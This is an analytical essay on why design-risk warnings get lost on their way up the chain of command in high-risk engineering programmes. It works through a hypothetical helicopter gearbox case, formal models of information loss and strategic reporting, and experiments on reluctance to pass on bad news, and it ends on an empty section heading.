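# Why leaders of high-risk development programmes do not hear of design risks

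## The route from an engineer's finding to the leader who answers for it

A high-risk development programme designs something new and puts it into use, where a failure could kill people or do very large damage. Examples are programmes for crewed spacecraft, airliners, armoured vehicles, deep-diving submersibles and the most capable AI models, whose own developers warn of very large harm. Thousands of people may work on one programme, but a single person or body, the accountable leader, answers for it. This may be a chief executive, a board of directors, a minister, or an official with a letter of appointment.

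Accountable leaders rarely test anything themselves. They learn about design flaws from other people, who have usually heard about them from someone else.

Under *The Teal Book* (Government Project Delivery, 2026), the British civil service's main guide to running projects, each programme has one senior responsible owner (SRO), the official who answers for it. Government Project Delivery's separate guidance for SROs distinguishes accountability from responsibility. An accountable person has to justify decisions to a higher authority and cannot share or delegate that duty. Any number of people can be responsible, meaning that they have some control over a piece of the work. Under Government Project Delivery's arrangements from April 2026, the SROs of the largest programmes answer to Parliament personally. NASA has a similar structure, in which the Administrator is at the top and answers to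 the President, while programme managers answer for the safe conduct of their own programmes (NASA, 2023).

The SRO should not also manage the programme, because Government Project Delivery sees a conflict of interest in one person holding both jobs. The rule is sensible, but it means the person who answers for the programme hears about the engineering second-hand.

### One overheating bearing

Suppose an engineer is testing the main gearbox of a new helicopter at full load on a test rig. In three of eleven long runs, one bearing reaches 140°C, above its limit of 120°C. She suspects that the oil channel is too narrow. If she is right, this is a design risk, meaning a chance that a product will fail or cause harm because of its design rather than how people use it. She writes a test note with the temperatures, the run times and her guess about the oil. Nobody above her will see as much detail,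 and she alone decides who gets the note.

Her team lead reads it and opens an entry in the issue register, the programme's list of problems. Government Project Delivery uses "issue" for something that has already happened, so the hot runs are an issue, while a seized gearbox in flight is still only a risk. A good entry names an event, its cause and its effect on the programme's objectives. Nobody knows the cause yet, so the lead writes "oil flow, under investigation". For the effect, he enters what he can estimate, a two-week delay to the rig tests.

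Whether the entry goes further is mostly up to the lead. Escalation means passing a problem to a higher level, either for a decision or so that people there know of it. Under Government Project Delivery's scheme, a team manager resolves problems and escalates the ones he cannot deal with. The lead judges for himself which those are, so a capable, confident lead will send less upwards than a nervous one. Programmes can add tolerances, thresholds that trigger escalation when a problem exceeds them, but somebody still has to judge how large the problem is. Sometimes there is little guidance to begin with. *Report of the Armoured Cavalry Programme (Ajax) Lessons Learned Review* (Sheldon, 2023), a lawyer's review of the British Army's troubled Ajax vehicle, found no single document with clear guidance on what to escalate and when. One official told Sheldon that fuller guidance might backfire,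 since people would either ignore whatever did not fit it or escalate everything.

If the lead does escalate, the project manager has the bearing on a list with, say, two hundred other entries. She orders a wider oil channel and limits running at full load to thirty minutes until the new part arrives. The safety engineers write that limit into the safety case, a written argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The argument holds up because the stated use is now narrower.

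She also writes the status report, a regular summary of progress and risk that managers send upwards, often with a red, amber or green rating. Government Project Delivery lists nine headings for a typical report, including schedule, costs, resources and benefits. The bearing would come under "risks and issues", or possibly "quality". The same guidance allows a report to highlight only the few risks the manager wants to draw attention to, and says these may not be the most important ones. It also warns that repeated editing on the way up causes delays and inaccuracies, and that in large, dispersed teams several layers of reporting can distort or lose vital information. It advises shortening the chain and checking formal reports against informal conversation.

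At the programme board, which supports the senior responsible owner (SRO) and which the SRO chairs, the bearing problem appears as one line on a slide: "Gearbox thermal margin: amber. Operating limit in place, new part due in spring." The SRO then decides whether to tell the level above, which is a sponsoring body and then ministers in a British department, or the chief executive and directors in a company. SROs keep that level informed and refer to it any decision beyond their own authority. A thirty-minute operating limit on a prototype is within that authority, so the SRO does not have to refer it. The programme manager generally drafts the report that goes up in the SRO's name.

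The headline of the report that reaches the leader is likely to be delivery confidence, a judgement of whether the programme will achieve what it promised. Under the *Delivery Confidence Guide for Review Teams*, written for outside reviewers, a project rates red if it will probably fail without superhuman and unplanned efforts. A problem with one bearing that has a workaround falls far short of that. The report may also be out of date, as at the British defence ministry, where quarterly reports to head office described the previous quarter.

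So the minister reads that deliveries remain on course for October. Everyone along the way wrote something true.

The exception report is a faster document for emergencies. Oxford Brookes University's *Exception report* page describes a fairly standard version, which the project manager writes for the board on forecasting that a project will exceed its set limits on budget, time, quality, resources or risk. The board would hear about the bearing this way only if the manager expected it to push the project past one of those limits, and she has just imposed an operating limit to prevent that.

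### Ways round the line of command

People outside the delivery team also check that a programme is as safe and as far along as its managers say, which is called assurance. British guidance describes three levels: the team's own controls, a check on behalf of senior management, and an independent review. Only the independent review is fully external. Independent reviews come before big decisions, and Government Project Delivery advises against leaving more than a year between reviews. According to the *Programme Team and SRO Briefing Note* (2026) from NISTA, the authority that oversees the government's largest programmes, the programme indicates when it needs a review, and the SRO or a team member fills in the risk form that starts the process. The largest programmes cannot skip the reviews that precede Treasury approvals. But a reviewer who works from the issue register will find the problem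 recorded as "oil flow, under investigation", with a two-week delay.

A go/no-go review is a meeting that decides whether a launch, flight, trial or release goes ahead. At "key decision points" in NASA's programmes, an independent board assesses whether the programme is ready for its next phase, and then a named authority decides. At the review for the helicopter's first flight, someone might ask about the gearbox and be told that the flight will last twenty minutes, well inside the limit. The flight would then be approved, and the decision would be correct for that flight.

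An independent channel lets people raise a concern without going through their line managers. NASA has an elaborate one, in which Technical Authorities for engineering, safety and health oversee programmes from outside. NASA appoints and funds them separately so that no programme manager controls their budget. NASA (2013) traces both this arrangement and the agency's protection of dissenting opinions to the inquiry into the loss of the space shuttle Columbia.

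Staff can also raise a Formal Dissent. The two sides write down which facts they agree on, set out their positions and present them jointly to the next level up. A dissenter who is unhappy with the outcome can appeal again, as far as the Administrator. The dissent goes up the normal management chain, but no manager in the chain can end it by failing to act. It must object to a decision and give a clear and sound rationale. These requirements spare managers a stream of vague objections, but they also exclude an engineer who has so far seen three tests run hot and can only guess at what that means. She would do better to take her concern to the engineering Technical Authority, though she may not know who that is.

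### When nothing breaks

The bearing was an easy case because a measurement exceeded a limit on a dated run, in front of a witness. If the bearing had seized and wrecked the gearbox, the project manager would have heard the same afternoon.

Suppose instead that it never passes 120°C but runs warm enough to wear things out. The problem is then one of serviceability: whether crews and mechanics can keep it working safely in use, with the maintenance, parts and restrictions it needs. Pilots complain of a hot cabin floor. Mechanics change a seal every thirty hours when the manual says three hundred. A squadron commander tells crews to avoid long hovers in summer. One pilot lands early with a warning light on and nothing more happens, which makes it a near miss, an event that could have been an accident but ended without serious harm. All of these people have met the same design flaw, but none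 has reported it as one. The pilots' complaint went to a medical officer, the requests for seals went to the stores, and the hovering rule became a local order.

Government Project Delivery notes that the first sighting of an issue may be only a symptom, and that one cause can produce issues in different parts of the work that look unrelated. It recommends that the issues manager look across the whole register for common causes. That works only if the seals and the hot floor are in the register. Each is well below any tolerance, so there is a good chance that nobody entered them.

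A manager can also reasonably respond to discomfort by asking for proof and then waiting. Restrictions on use are worse in a way, because on paper they count as the solution. Sheldon records that Ajax's makers and the defence ministry's procurement arm signed a safety case that relied on limits on use where the evidence for a safe design was incomplete. Any one restriction may be sensible, but a dozen together may leave the army with a helicopter that cannot do the job it was bought for, even though no single decision looked like a decision to buy such a helicopter.

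The consequences of decisions also come late. When a programme closes, responsibility for delivering its benefits may pass to someone else, but Government Project Delivery still holds the senior responsible owner to account for the earlier decisions.

### What haste changes

Programmes in a hurry start building before they have finished designing. While the helicopter exists only as drawings and two prototypes, widening an oil channel means changing a drawing, but once forty airframes are on the production line, it means rebuilding all forty. The team lead therefore knows that each month he spends looking for the cause before telling anyone adds to the cost of the problem he will eventually have to report. Buyers normally protect themselves by dividing the work into phases and releasing only enough money for the next one, and they lose some of that protection when the phases overlap. They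 have reasons to overlap them anyway. With Ajax, the ministry committed to manufacture early partly so that the contractor would invest early in production.

If a programme's delivery date cannot move, the programme usually has to shorten its tests or accept a lesser fix. A redesign delays the first delivery and a thirty-minute limit does not, so people can choose the limit every time without wanting an unsafe helicopter. Sheldon thought there was a clear strategic case for the Ajax date, which people in the programme treated as "immovable", but he still found that the emphasis on it led to compromises on safety. According to a 2019 British government report on transport projects, which he also quotes, politicians often set in-service dates before they have formal advice or enough evidence. The report recommended using a range of dates until the uncertainty comes down.

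### Four points of failure

Between the test rig and the minister, the route can fail at four points.

- Nobody finds the flaw. The rig runs last twenty minutes, the bearing overheats after forty, and there is no test note to pass on.
- Somebody finds it and does not pass it up. The engineer waits for a twelfth run, or the team lead is sure he can fix it by Friday.
- It changes on the way. "140 against a limit of 120, cause unknown" becomes "thermal margin: amber".
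- It arrives and the leader does not act on it. The SRO reads an accurate account, and the flights go on as planned.

The third needs care, because every level has to shorten what it receives. No minister can read eleven test notes on each of several thousand parts. Shortening becomes a failure when it removes something that would have changed the leader's decision, and the person shortening it often can't tell. The fourth is awkward because accepting a risk openly, after hearing the case against it, is part of a leader's job. Some of what later looks like inaction was a defensible decision that turned out badly.

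People at the two ends of the route will also describe the same failure differently. If the bearing problem reached the SRO as an amber line on a slide, the engineer can honestly say that she warned the leadership, and the SRO can honestly say that nobody did. The right remedy depends on whose account is closer to the truth, because longer tests won't help if a manager softened the warning, and neither will a hotline if nobody has found the flaw.

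Researchers have formally modelled how messages pass through layers of management, run experiments on who passes on bad news and who withholds it, surveyed staff, and studied project records and hotline data. Official inquiries have used documents and interviews to reconstruct single programmes at NASA and in the British Army, and courts and accident investigators have done something similar for Boeing and the submersible company OceanGate. The evidence on frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, includes incident reports, leaked emails, testimony and the companies' own written rules. Much of this material exists because something had already gone wrong, so it is prone to hindsight bias, the tendency of people who know the outcome to see earlier warnings as clearer than they were. Risk registers also held many warnings that came to nothing, and accident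 investigators have little reason to count them.

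## Formal models of how warnings are lost in a hierarchy

Economists have tried since the 1960s to work out how much of what junior staff know can reach the top of a large organisation. Their models reduce a programme to a few assumptions, such as how many people handle a message and what each of them wants, which makes it easier to see why information is lost. Four of the models fit the helicopter gearbox case well. This section uses invented figures to illustrate how each mechanism works, so the results do not show how often it operates.

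### Losses at each hand-off

Gordon Tullock, an economist who had spent nine years in the US Foreign Service, thought that information moves through a bureaucracy much as it does in the children's game "whispering down the lane", where each child repeats what the last one whispered. According to Coyne's *The Politics of Bureaucracy and the Failure of Post-War Reconstruction*, Tullock argued in his 1965 book that distortion grows with the number of people in the chain and the complexity of the message. His remedy was to let subordinates make more decisions, so that messages pass through fewer people.

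*Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (Williamson, 1967) expresses the idea as a formula. Each subordinate achieves only a fraction α of what the superior intended, and nobody further along makes up the loss. If α is the same at every level, an organisation with n levels keeps αⁿ⁻¹ of the original. Williamson meant this to apply to reports going up as well as orders coming down. *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) gives an example. If 90% of the top manager's instructions reach the middle manager correctly, and 95% of those reach the worker correctly, the worker correctly receives 0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5% of them.

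The gearbox warning has five hand-offs to get through: from the engineer to the team lead, and then to the project manager, the programme manager, the SRO and the minister. Suppose each hand-off keeps it intact with probability 0.8, whatever happened at the others. Its chance of still being intact is 0.64 after two hand-offs, 0.51 after three, 0.41 after four and 0.33 after five. Two warnings in three fail to arrive, although everyone in the chain correctly passes on four out of five. (Tullock expected the error to "increase exponentially" with the length of the chain, in a passage that the economics website Econlib quotes. Strictly, it is the surviving share that shrinks exponentially, since the error can't exceed 100%.)

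If the engineer also has an independent channel with five hand-offs of the same quality, the warning fails only if both routes fail. This has probability 0.67 × 0.67 = 0.45, so the warning gets through with probability 0.55. A second route with only two hand-offs would carry the warning 64% of the time by itself, and the two routes together would carry it 76% of the time. The routes must be independent for these figures to hold. If the engineer must go through her team lead and project manager before the two five-step routes divide, the combined probability drops from 0.55 to 0.49.

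Williamson gave two reasons why even a careful person would lose a fifth of a message. The first is that people change a message as they pass it on, an idea he took from the psychologist Frederic Bartlett. Bartlett had subjects reproduce a story or picture one after another, each working from the previous version. After eighteen people had redrawn a line drawing of an owl in turn, it had become a recognisable cat. The subjects were often satisfied that they had kept everything important. The second reason is that a busy top executive can learn about new parts of a growing organisation only by hearing less about the old ones. Williamson stated that the loss occurs even where subordinates want exactly what their superiors want.

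Anthony Downs, an economist who consulted for the RAND Corporation, thought that the errors also tend to run in one direction. In *A Theory of Bureaucracy* (1964), a summary of his theory published before the full-length book, he assumed that officials act out of self-interest at least part of the time. They therefore distort what they relay upwards, and in a tall hierarchy the people at the top may get an overly optimistic picture that reflects their own preconceptions. Suppose the engineer expects a ten-week delay and each of the five people who pass on the estimate, herself included, takes off a fifth. The minister hears that the delay will be just over three weeks. If she knew the discount, she could multiply by three, but in practice some people shade their reports and others don't, and she can't tell which. Downs therefore wanted duplicate channels and ways round the middle levels,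 which look inefficient but which the people at the top need to check how much the official channel distorts reports.

The model's weak point is its assumption that a warning has the same 0.8 chance of surviving every hand-off. People would pass on "the gearbox has seized" more reliably than "one bearing ran warm", and they can forward a written test note unchanged, whereas Bartlett's subjects had to reproduce their material afresh. Levels are also hard to count. The Volcker Alliance's *People on People on People* puts the layers of appointees in US cabinet departments at seventeen under Kennedy and seventy-one when Trump took office in 2017. If warnings had to cross seventy-one hand-offs at 0.8 each, about one in eight million would arrive, so people evidently skip levels or repeat themselves until somebody listens.

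The economists Robin Marris and Dennis Mueller objected that effective monitoring can stop errors from building up. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reply that no copy can be more faithful than its original. This is true, but a project manager who doubts a summary can telephone the test engineer instead of relying on the copy. According to a separate Econlib article, layers are useful because a larger organisation of experts gathers more information than one person could, even though it passes on each piece less reliably.

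Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn also model the process over time. In their simulation, a boss asks a subordinate for information, and the less she already knows, the worse her questions and the answers she gets. Control collapsed suddenly in eight of ten runs, each lasting a hundred decision periods. They report that control did not collapse in an earlier version, before they assumed that answers deteriorate more than proportionally as questions get worse. The spiral is plausible, since a leader who has never heard of a design risk will not ask about it, but the sudden collapse depends on that assumption.

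### Five people who each know a little

Warnings can also fail to arrive when nobody drops or distorts one, because everybody follows a sensible rule about when to speak up.

In the example of the warm-running bearing, the pilot, the mechanic and three other people have each noticed one odd sign. Suppose that 5% of new gearbox designs have a serious oil-flow flaw, and that each sign turns up for 40% of observers when the flaw is there and for 20% when it isn't. Each sign is then twice as likely with the flaw as without it, a likelihood ratio of 2.

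Suppose a problem has a 5% chance of being a serious flaw, which is odds of 1 to 19, and five people each see a different sign that doubles those odds. One sign raises the odds to 2 to 19, a probability of 2/21, or 9.5%. If the programme's rule is to report anything with at least a 10% chance of being a serious flaw, each person correctly calculates 9.5% and reports nothing. The five signs together double the odds five times, to 32 to 19, which is a probability of 32/51, or 63%. Even two signs would have been enough, since odds of 4 to 19 are a probability of 17%, so only two of the five people needed to compare what they had seen.

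Lowering the threshold to 9% would bring in all five reports. It would also bring in a report from everyone who notices one odd sign on a sound gearbox, so 19 of every 21 reports based on a single sign would be false alarms. Managers have good reason to set thresholds, and staff have to set their own where they have little guidance, as on Ajax. Letting people enter a weak sign in the issue register without claiming that it means anything would be less of a burden than lowering the threshold.

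The doubling works only if the signs are independent. If all five people were on the same flight on the same hot afternoon, they have one sign between them, and the probability goes back to 9.5%. Even a modest chance of this does a lot of damage. Say there is a one in ten chance that the five observations share a single source, so that either all five people see the sign or none does. The likelihood ratio for five matching signs is then

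(0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.4⁵) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.2⁵) ≈ 2.4

where it was 32 before, and the pooled probability is 11%. Five genuinely separate signs would rarely all turn up, so once they have, a shared source is the likelier explanation.

A worse problem is that the 63% leaves out the people who noticed nothing. Suppose twenty people were in a position to see a sign and fifteen didn't. Each person who saw nothing is also evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. Multiplying 32 by 0.75 fifteen times gives about 0.43, which puts the probability of a flaw at 2.2%, lower than before anyone looked. It falls because about four people in twenty would see something odd on a sound gearbox and about eight on a flawed one, and five is closer to four. The 63% is correct only if those five were the only people who could have noticed, and an inquiry that works backwards from a crash will find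 the five but may never interview the fifteen.

It also matters who pools the information. *How sharing information can garble experts' advice* (Elliott, Golub and Kirilenko, 2014) models experts who each recommend an action and who weigh false alarms against missed problems differently from the leader. Sharing information makes each expert better at avoiding errors but can leave the leader with worse advice. For example, experts who have compared notes may all give the same verdict, whereas a leader who had heard them separately could have counted a three-to-two split. On that reasoning, the leader should receive the raw evidence along with the verdict.

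### When the manager wants slightly less done

The manager who drafts a helicopter programme's status report usually wants a safe aircraft, as the leader does, but a pause in testing hurts her more, so she prefers a slightly milder response to any given problem. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses how much someone in her position can credibly tell the leader when no message carries a penalty and nobody can check what she says.

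The lecture slides *Cheap Talk* set out the standard textbook case. A problem's severity is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and only the manager sees it. She sends the leader a message, and the leader chooses a response between 0 (do nothing) and 1 (ground the fleet). The leader wants the response to equal the severity, and the leader's loss is the square of any difference. The manager's loss works the same way, except that she wants the response to be 0.1 below the severity. Each knows what the other wants.

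Exact figures would not stay believable. If the leader believed them, a manager who saw 0.6 would report 0.5 to get the response she wanted. The leader would learn to add 0.1 back, and the manager would then take off more.

A rough message can stay believable. Suppose there are two, "minor" and "serious", with a border at severity x. On hearing "minor" the leader knows only that the severity is between 0 and x, so her best response is the midpoint, x/2. On hearing "serious" it is (1 + x)/2. The manager will respect the border only if, at exactly x, she doesn't care which response she gets. Her preferred response there, x − 0.1, must therefore lie halfway between the two:

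x − 0.1 = ½ [x/2 + (1 + x)/2] = x/2 + 0.25

which gives x = 0.7. The leader responds with 0.35 to "minor" and 0.85 to "serious". A manager who sees 0.7 would like 0.6, which is 0.25 away from both. One who sees 0.9 would like 0.8, so she admits that the problem is serious, because the response to "minor" would be far too weak even for her.

If the manager's and the leader's wishes differ by a, the border between two messages is at 0.5 + 2a. The border reaches 1 when a is 0.25, and at that gap or any larger one "minor" covers everything and the leader learns nothing. Three messages are possible only if a is below 1/12. The table gives the best outcome the two can reach. There is always a worse one, in which the manager talks at random and the leader ignores her. The last column is the leader's average squared error, as a share of what it would be if the leader heard nothing.

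| Gap in aims | Usable messages | Borders | Leader's remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.53 and 0.87 | 19% |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.70 | 37% |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.90 | 73% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 100% |

At a gap of 0.1, the manager's ratings can separate only two levels of severity, so a red, amber and green scale has one colour too many. Written definitions can't fix this, because the border between colours settles where the manager is indifferent between them. The leader can trust red, which covers only the worst 30% of cases. She learns less from green, which covers everything from trivial faults to a severity of 0.7. An SRO therefore has more reason to question a green rating than a red one.

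The manager doesn't gain from her vagueness either. Her average loss is 0.041, against 0.01 if she could commit to reporting exactly and the leader believed her. She can't commit because she would be tempted to shade the figure each time she reported. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrects errors in the original proof, and the theorem stands.

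The difference between an adviser's preferences and the leader's can be innocent. In *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013), the adviser shares the leader's preferences except that he ignores the value to her of choosing none of the projects on offer. That is enough to make him recommend the project that looks better on paper, even when another would be better for both of them. An engineer who is choosing between two repairs and never considers scrapping the gearbox is in that position. Grenadier, Malenko and Malenko (2015) applied similar reasoning to the timing of decisions such as closing a plant or launching a product. If the adviser would rather act later than the leader would, the leader often learns everything, but only after an inefficient delay. A manager who hopes to avoid cancellation may well report a problem honestly, but months late.

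Managers can't safely report whatever they like, because the engineer's note contains temperatures and run times, reviewers can ask to see it, and a manager who invents data risks her career. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts Crawford and Sobel's approach with an older one in which people can withhold evidence but can't fake it. In the older approach, leaders should be able to infer bad news from silence. Managers with the best test results publish them, so those who stay silent look worse than average. The better ones among the silent then publish too, and so on down to the worst. This requires a leader who draws the right conclusion from silence, and disclosure was less complete in the laboratory. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended on how they expected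 receivers to act, and their expectations were correct on average. Verifiable evidence therefore mainly helps a leader who asks for it.

### Paying for bad news

Leaders also influence what their managers want, through pay, promotion and praise. In *Is no news bad news*, Levitt and Snyder (1997) modelled a manager who learns early and privately how likely a project is to succeed, and a leader who would like to know. They concluded that contracts must reward people for reporting bad news, and that acting on the news has a drawback for the leader.

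A small example shows where the price comes from. Working hard is as bad for the manager as losing £12,000. Half of all designs have a serious flaw, and the manager learns midway whether hers does. A sound design succeeds 90% of the time if she has worked hard and 50% if she hasn't. A flawed design succeeds 30% of the time if she has worked hard and 10% if she hasn't. The leader can't observe effort or fine anyone, and pays a bonus for success.

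Suppose first that the leader never cancels anything. Averaged over both kinds of design, hard work raises the chance of success from 30% to 60%. With a bonus of 40 for success, hard work adds 0.3 × 40 = 12 to the expected payment, which is just enough to make it worthwhile. The average bonus paid is 0.6 × 40 = 24. The leader can also ask about flaws and get an honest answer without paying extra, because the project goes ahead whatever the answer is.

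If the leader cancels flawed projects, a hard-working manager who reports a flaw gives up a 30% chance of the bonus, so the leader has to pay at least 30% of the bonus for the report. An idle manager with a flawed design collects the same payment. Hard work therefore makes a difference only when the design is sound, which cuts its effect on the manager's chance of a bonus from 30 percentage points to 20. The bonus has to rise to 60 and the payment for a warning to 18, which raises the leader's average bill by 12 per project, to 36. The extra 12 per project amounts to 24 for each project she cancels. If continuing with a flawed design would lose her only 10, she does better not to cancel it.

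Levitt and Snyder found that a leader can get news about a project without cost if and only if the news won't lead her to intervene in a way that affects the outcome. They also found that, where she can, she should commit in advance not to cancel some projects that she expects to lose money.

That last piece of advice suits a consumer product that may flop. In a programme whose failure could kill people, the loss from pressing on is far larger than 24, so the leader should pay for the warning and act on it. The model fits engineers and officials only loosely, since few of them have a bonus that depends on the project's success, and promotion decisions are harder to write into a contract. The extra cost arises because the same person does the work and gives the warning. NASA's Technical Authorities separate these roles, although an outsider will often learn of the flaw later than the manager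 would.

In many jobs there is no clear outcome to reward, so a supervisor judges the work by opinion. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, showed that when a firm uses these judgements to motivate staff, it also gives them a reason to agree with the supervisor. Suppose a gearbox is equally likely to be sound or flawed. An engineer's investigation gets the right answer 80% of the time, and her supervisor's quick look gets it 70% of the time. The supervisor can't see how hard she worked, so he rewards her when her answer matches his. If she knows nothing about his view, she does best to report her true finding, which matches his 62% of the time (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3). But suppose she finds a flaw and has heard a hint that he thinks the gearbox is sound. If such hints are right more than 62% of the time, she does better to report no flaw, and the supervisor does not hear a finding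 more reliable than his own.

Prendergast concluded that firms may sensibly give up incentive pay to keep their staff honest. Ewerhart and Schmitz, in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, show that firms don't have to choose, because a well-designed contract can get workers both to make the effort and to report truthfully. This is a strong theoretical objection, since it removes the trade-off that Prendergast took to be general. It is less reassuring for a government department, where an annual appraisal and a manager's good opinion mostly take the place of such a contract.

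### How much goes missing in practice

These models are most useful for showing that a warning can fail to reach a leader even when nobody buried it. In Williamson's model, subordinates fully share their boss's aims. The five people with weak signs all follow the reporting rule exactly. In Crawford and Sobel's model, the manager's preferences differ from the leader's by a tenth of the scale, and she would commit to reporting honestly if she could. An inquiry therefore needs more evidence than the leader's not hearing a warning to conclude that someone concealed it.

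These models don't show how large the losses are. If 95% of warnings survive each hand-off, 77% survive five hand-offs, but if 60% survive each one, only 8% do. Both rates sound reasonable to someone who has worked in a large organisation, and the theory doesn't favour either. Nearly fifty years after Williamson's formula, Reitzig and Maciejovsky (2015) still began *Corporate Hierarchy and Vertical Information Flow Inside the Firm* by saying that little is known about how hierarchies affect managers' willingness to pass information upwards. Since the 1970s, experimenters have directly measured reluctance to report bad news, but in simpler settings than a company.

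The size matters because a remedy for one problem can leave another unsolved or make it worse. Removing a management layer reduces the losses in transmission but does nothing for five people who are each at 9.5%. Outside reviewers have less reason to want a mild response, but they add a hand-off. A programme that pays for warnings will get some from people who did no work.

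## Experiments on passing on bad news

The economists' models do not establish how readily people pass on a warning in practice. Experimenters can measure some of this behaviour by randomly assigning people either bad news or good news to deliver and comparing what the two groups do.

### Messengers with nothing to lose

In 1970 the psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser named the "MUM effect", from "keeping Mum about Undesirable Messages". Earlier experiments had found something similar, but their participants were also trying to make a good impression. According to The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect*, Rosen and Tesser tried to leave the badness of the news as the only reason for silence, ruling out others such as the recipient's earlier behaviour, a relationship between the two people, or an obvious reward or punishment for the messenger. Their participants learned that another student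 should phone home about good or bad news, and passed on the full message more often when the news was good.

Some reluctance to pass on bad news remains even when the messenger will never meet the recipient. For *Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown* (1979), O'Neal, Levine and Frank left postcards on public transport in Paris, Madrid, London, Geneva and Frankfurt, as if someone had lost them. Except in Madrid, finders sent on more of the cards with favourable messages, but only when the message was important. The same pattern would be a problem for reporting design risks, because leaders most need to hear the important messages.

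Researchers disagree about why people are reluctant to pass on bad news. In *Sharing Good and Bad News with Friends and Strangers* (2013), one woman in each of 165 pairs gave the other good or bad news while the experimenters timed her. The women were reluctant to give bad news to both friends and strangers, and the results were best explained by worry about how they would look. In *It's More Than Self-Presentation*, 309 participants gave good or bad news to someone who had contacted them in person, by text or by email. They were more reluctant to give bad news whatever the channel, but their reluctance was better explained by a private fear of upsetting the recipient.

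The two explanations suggest different remedies. An anonymous hotline protects a messenger who fears for her image. If she mostly dreads upsetting the project manager, a manager who takes bad news calmly will probably help her more. Dibble and Levine (2010), in *Breaking Good and Bad News*, also raised the possibility that people are eager to share good news, and designed an experiment with 114 participants to distinguish this from reluctance to share bad news. Either tendency would bring good news to a leader sooner than bad news.

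### Messages to a superior

A programme's engineers report to people who can affect their careers. Rosen and Tesser had deliberately excluded this kind of relationship from their experiments, but in 1974 Charles O'Reilly and Karlene Roberts included it. Their participants played members of an organisation and sent information up, down or sideways. Both the direction and the sender's trust in the receiver changed what they passed on. O'Reilly followed this in 1978 with more laboratory and field studies, in which people who distrusted the receiver suppressed more information, especially if it reflected badly on themselves. Other research of the period, as Reitzig and Maciejovsky read it, suggested that people were particularly reluctant to give superiors negative information.

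Reitzig and Maciejovsky studied how managers pass on ideas for improvement, rather than warnings. They analysed 9,765 decisions by middle managers at a large consumer goods company about whether to send a colleague's idea up for a company-wide assessment. Managers in business units with steeper hierarchies sent up fewer ideas. One more manager at a unit's second-highest level was associated with roughly 10% fewer ideas sent up.

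In one experiment, sixty students played middle managers who decided which of ten ideas to send up in each round, to either one or two superiors. Half the ideas were good. A student could pay to learn an idea's true quality and had enough money to check six of the ten. Everyone's pay fell when the company rejected a good idea or adopted a poor one. When this was the only penalty, having a second superior made no significant difference to how many ideas students sent up. Some students also had to pay a fine of 400 units for wrongly sending up a poor idea, and for them a second superior reduced the number very slightly. Others paid 200 units for every idea they sent up, which represented the time they would spend answering questions about it. These students sent up about two fewer ideas out of ten when they had two superiors instead of one.

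Reitzig and Maciejovsky conclude that the bother of passing something up the hierarchy deters people far more than the fear of being wrong. The way they set the fine and the charge probably exaggerates this, because a student could escape the fine by sending up only ideas she had checked but could not avoid the charge. Even so, the result fits the gearbox case. An engineer who expects three meetings and a form for every entry in the issue register has a reason to wait for a twelfth test run, and she still has that reason after being told that nobody will blame her.

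### Reporting a software project in trouble

Among the experiments closest to a real programme, the largest group comes from information systems researchers, mainly Mark Keil and H. Jeff Smith. In a typical experiment, participants read about a troubled software project, imagine working on it and state how willing they would be to report its true condition. The researchers borrowed a three-step model of whistle-blowing, in which a person decides first whether somebody ought to report the problem, then whether she is responsible for reporting it, and then whether she is willing to.

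In *Keeping Mum as the Project Goes Under*, Smith, Keil and Depledge (2001) varied how much damage the project's failure would do and how much wrongdoing the participant had seen. They asked about reporting inside and outside the organisation and found some differences. They concluded that their model explained a significant part of people's reluctance to report.

Fifteen years later, *The Trouble with Troubled Projects* (Petter, Randolph and colleagues, 2016) repeated the experiment almost exactly and confirmed only some of this. People who thought somebody should report the news again felt more responsible for reporting it, though only to people inside the organisation. Wrongdoing had no significant effect on how responsible they felt, and seeing more risk in the project did not necessarily make them think it needed reporting. People who felt more responsible were more reluctant to tell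 someone in their chain of command, whereas in the original experiment they were less reluctant.

That reversal is hard to explain, and it would be unwise to base a reporting policy on either version. Petter and colleagues suggest that corporate scandals and later laws may have changed how people think about wrongdoing. For design risks, the result on risk matters more than the failed result on wrongdoing, because a flaw such as a narrow oil channel usually doesn't involve misconduct. An engineer may be convinced that the gearbox is dangerous and still not think she should report it.

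Blame has a clearer effect on reporting. *Overcoming the Mum Effect in IT Project Reporting* (Park, Im and Keil, 2008) compared projects in which an outside supplier was at fault with projects in which it wasn't. A client's employee may be more likely to report a problem to her own management when the supplier caused it, provided the supplier can't hide it entirely. *Reporting bad news on software projects* (Keil, Im and Mähring) describes a similar role-play in the United States and South Korea, in which some participants could shift the blame. This significantly affected the Americans' willingness to report but not the Koreans'. So the minister has a better chance of hearing about a flaw in the oil channel if a subcontractor designed it than if the engineer's own team did.

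Park and colleagues also tested time pressure. They found that urgency affected willingness to report only indirectly, and suggest that managers could encourage reporting by stressing how little time remains to fix defects before delivery. In hurried programmes, though, an immovable date makes bad news unwelcome. A manager who means "we have three weeks left to fix this" can easily be heard as saying "we deliver in three weeks whatever happens", which gives people a reason to keep quiet.

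The series grew to include studies of whole organisations. In *Organizational Silence and Whistle-Blowing on IT Projects*, Park and Keil used a role-play to examine how a company's policies, its managers' habits and the social distance between staff and top managers create a climate of silence. *The Pitfalls of Project Status Reporting*, an article for executives in MIT Sloan Management Review, draws on fourteen studies of this kind. In *Context and Timing in Bad News Reporting*, Sarkar, Keil and Lee (2015) found no research that sorted bad news into types or followed how people report it over a project's life. A misunderstood requirement is easy to admit in the first month of a project and very hard to admit in the last, but in most of these role-plays participants faced the problem at only one point in the project.

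### Hearing the news and carrying on

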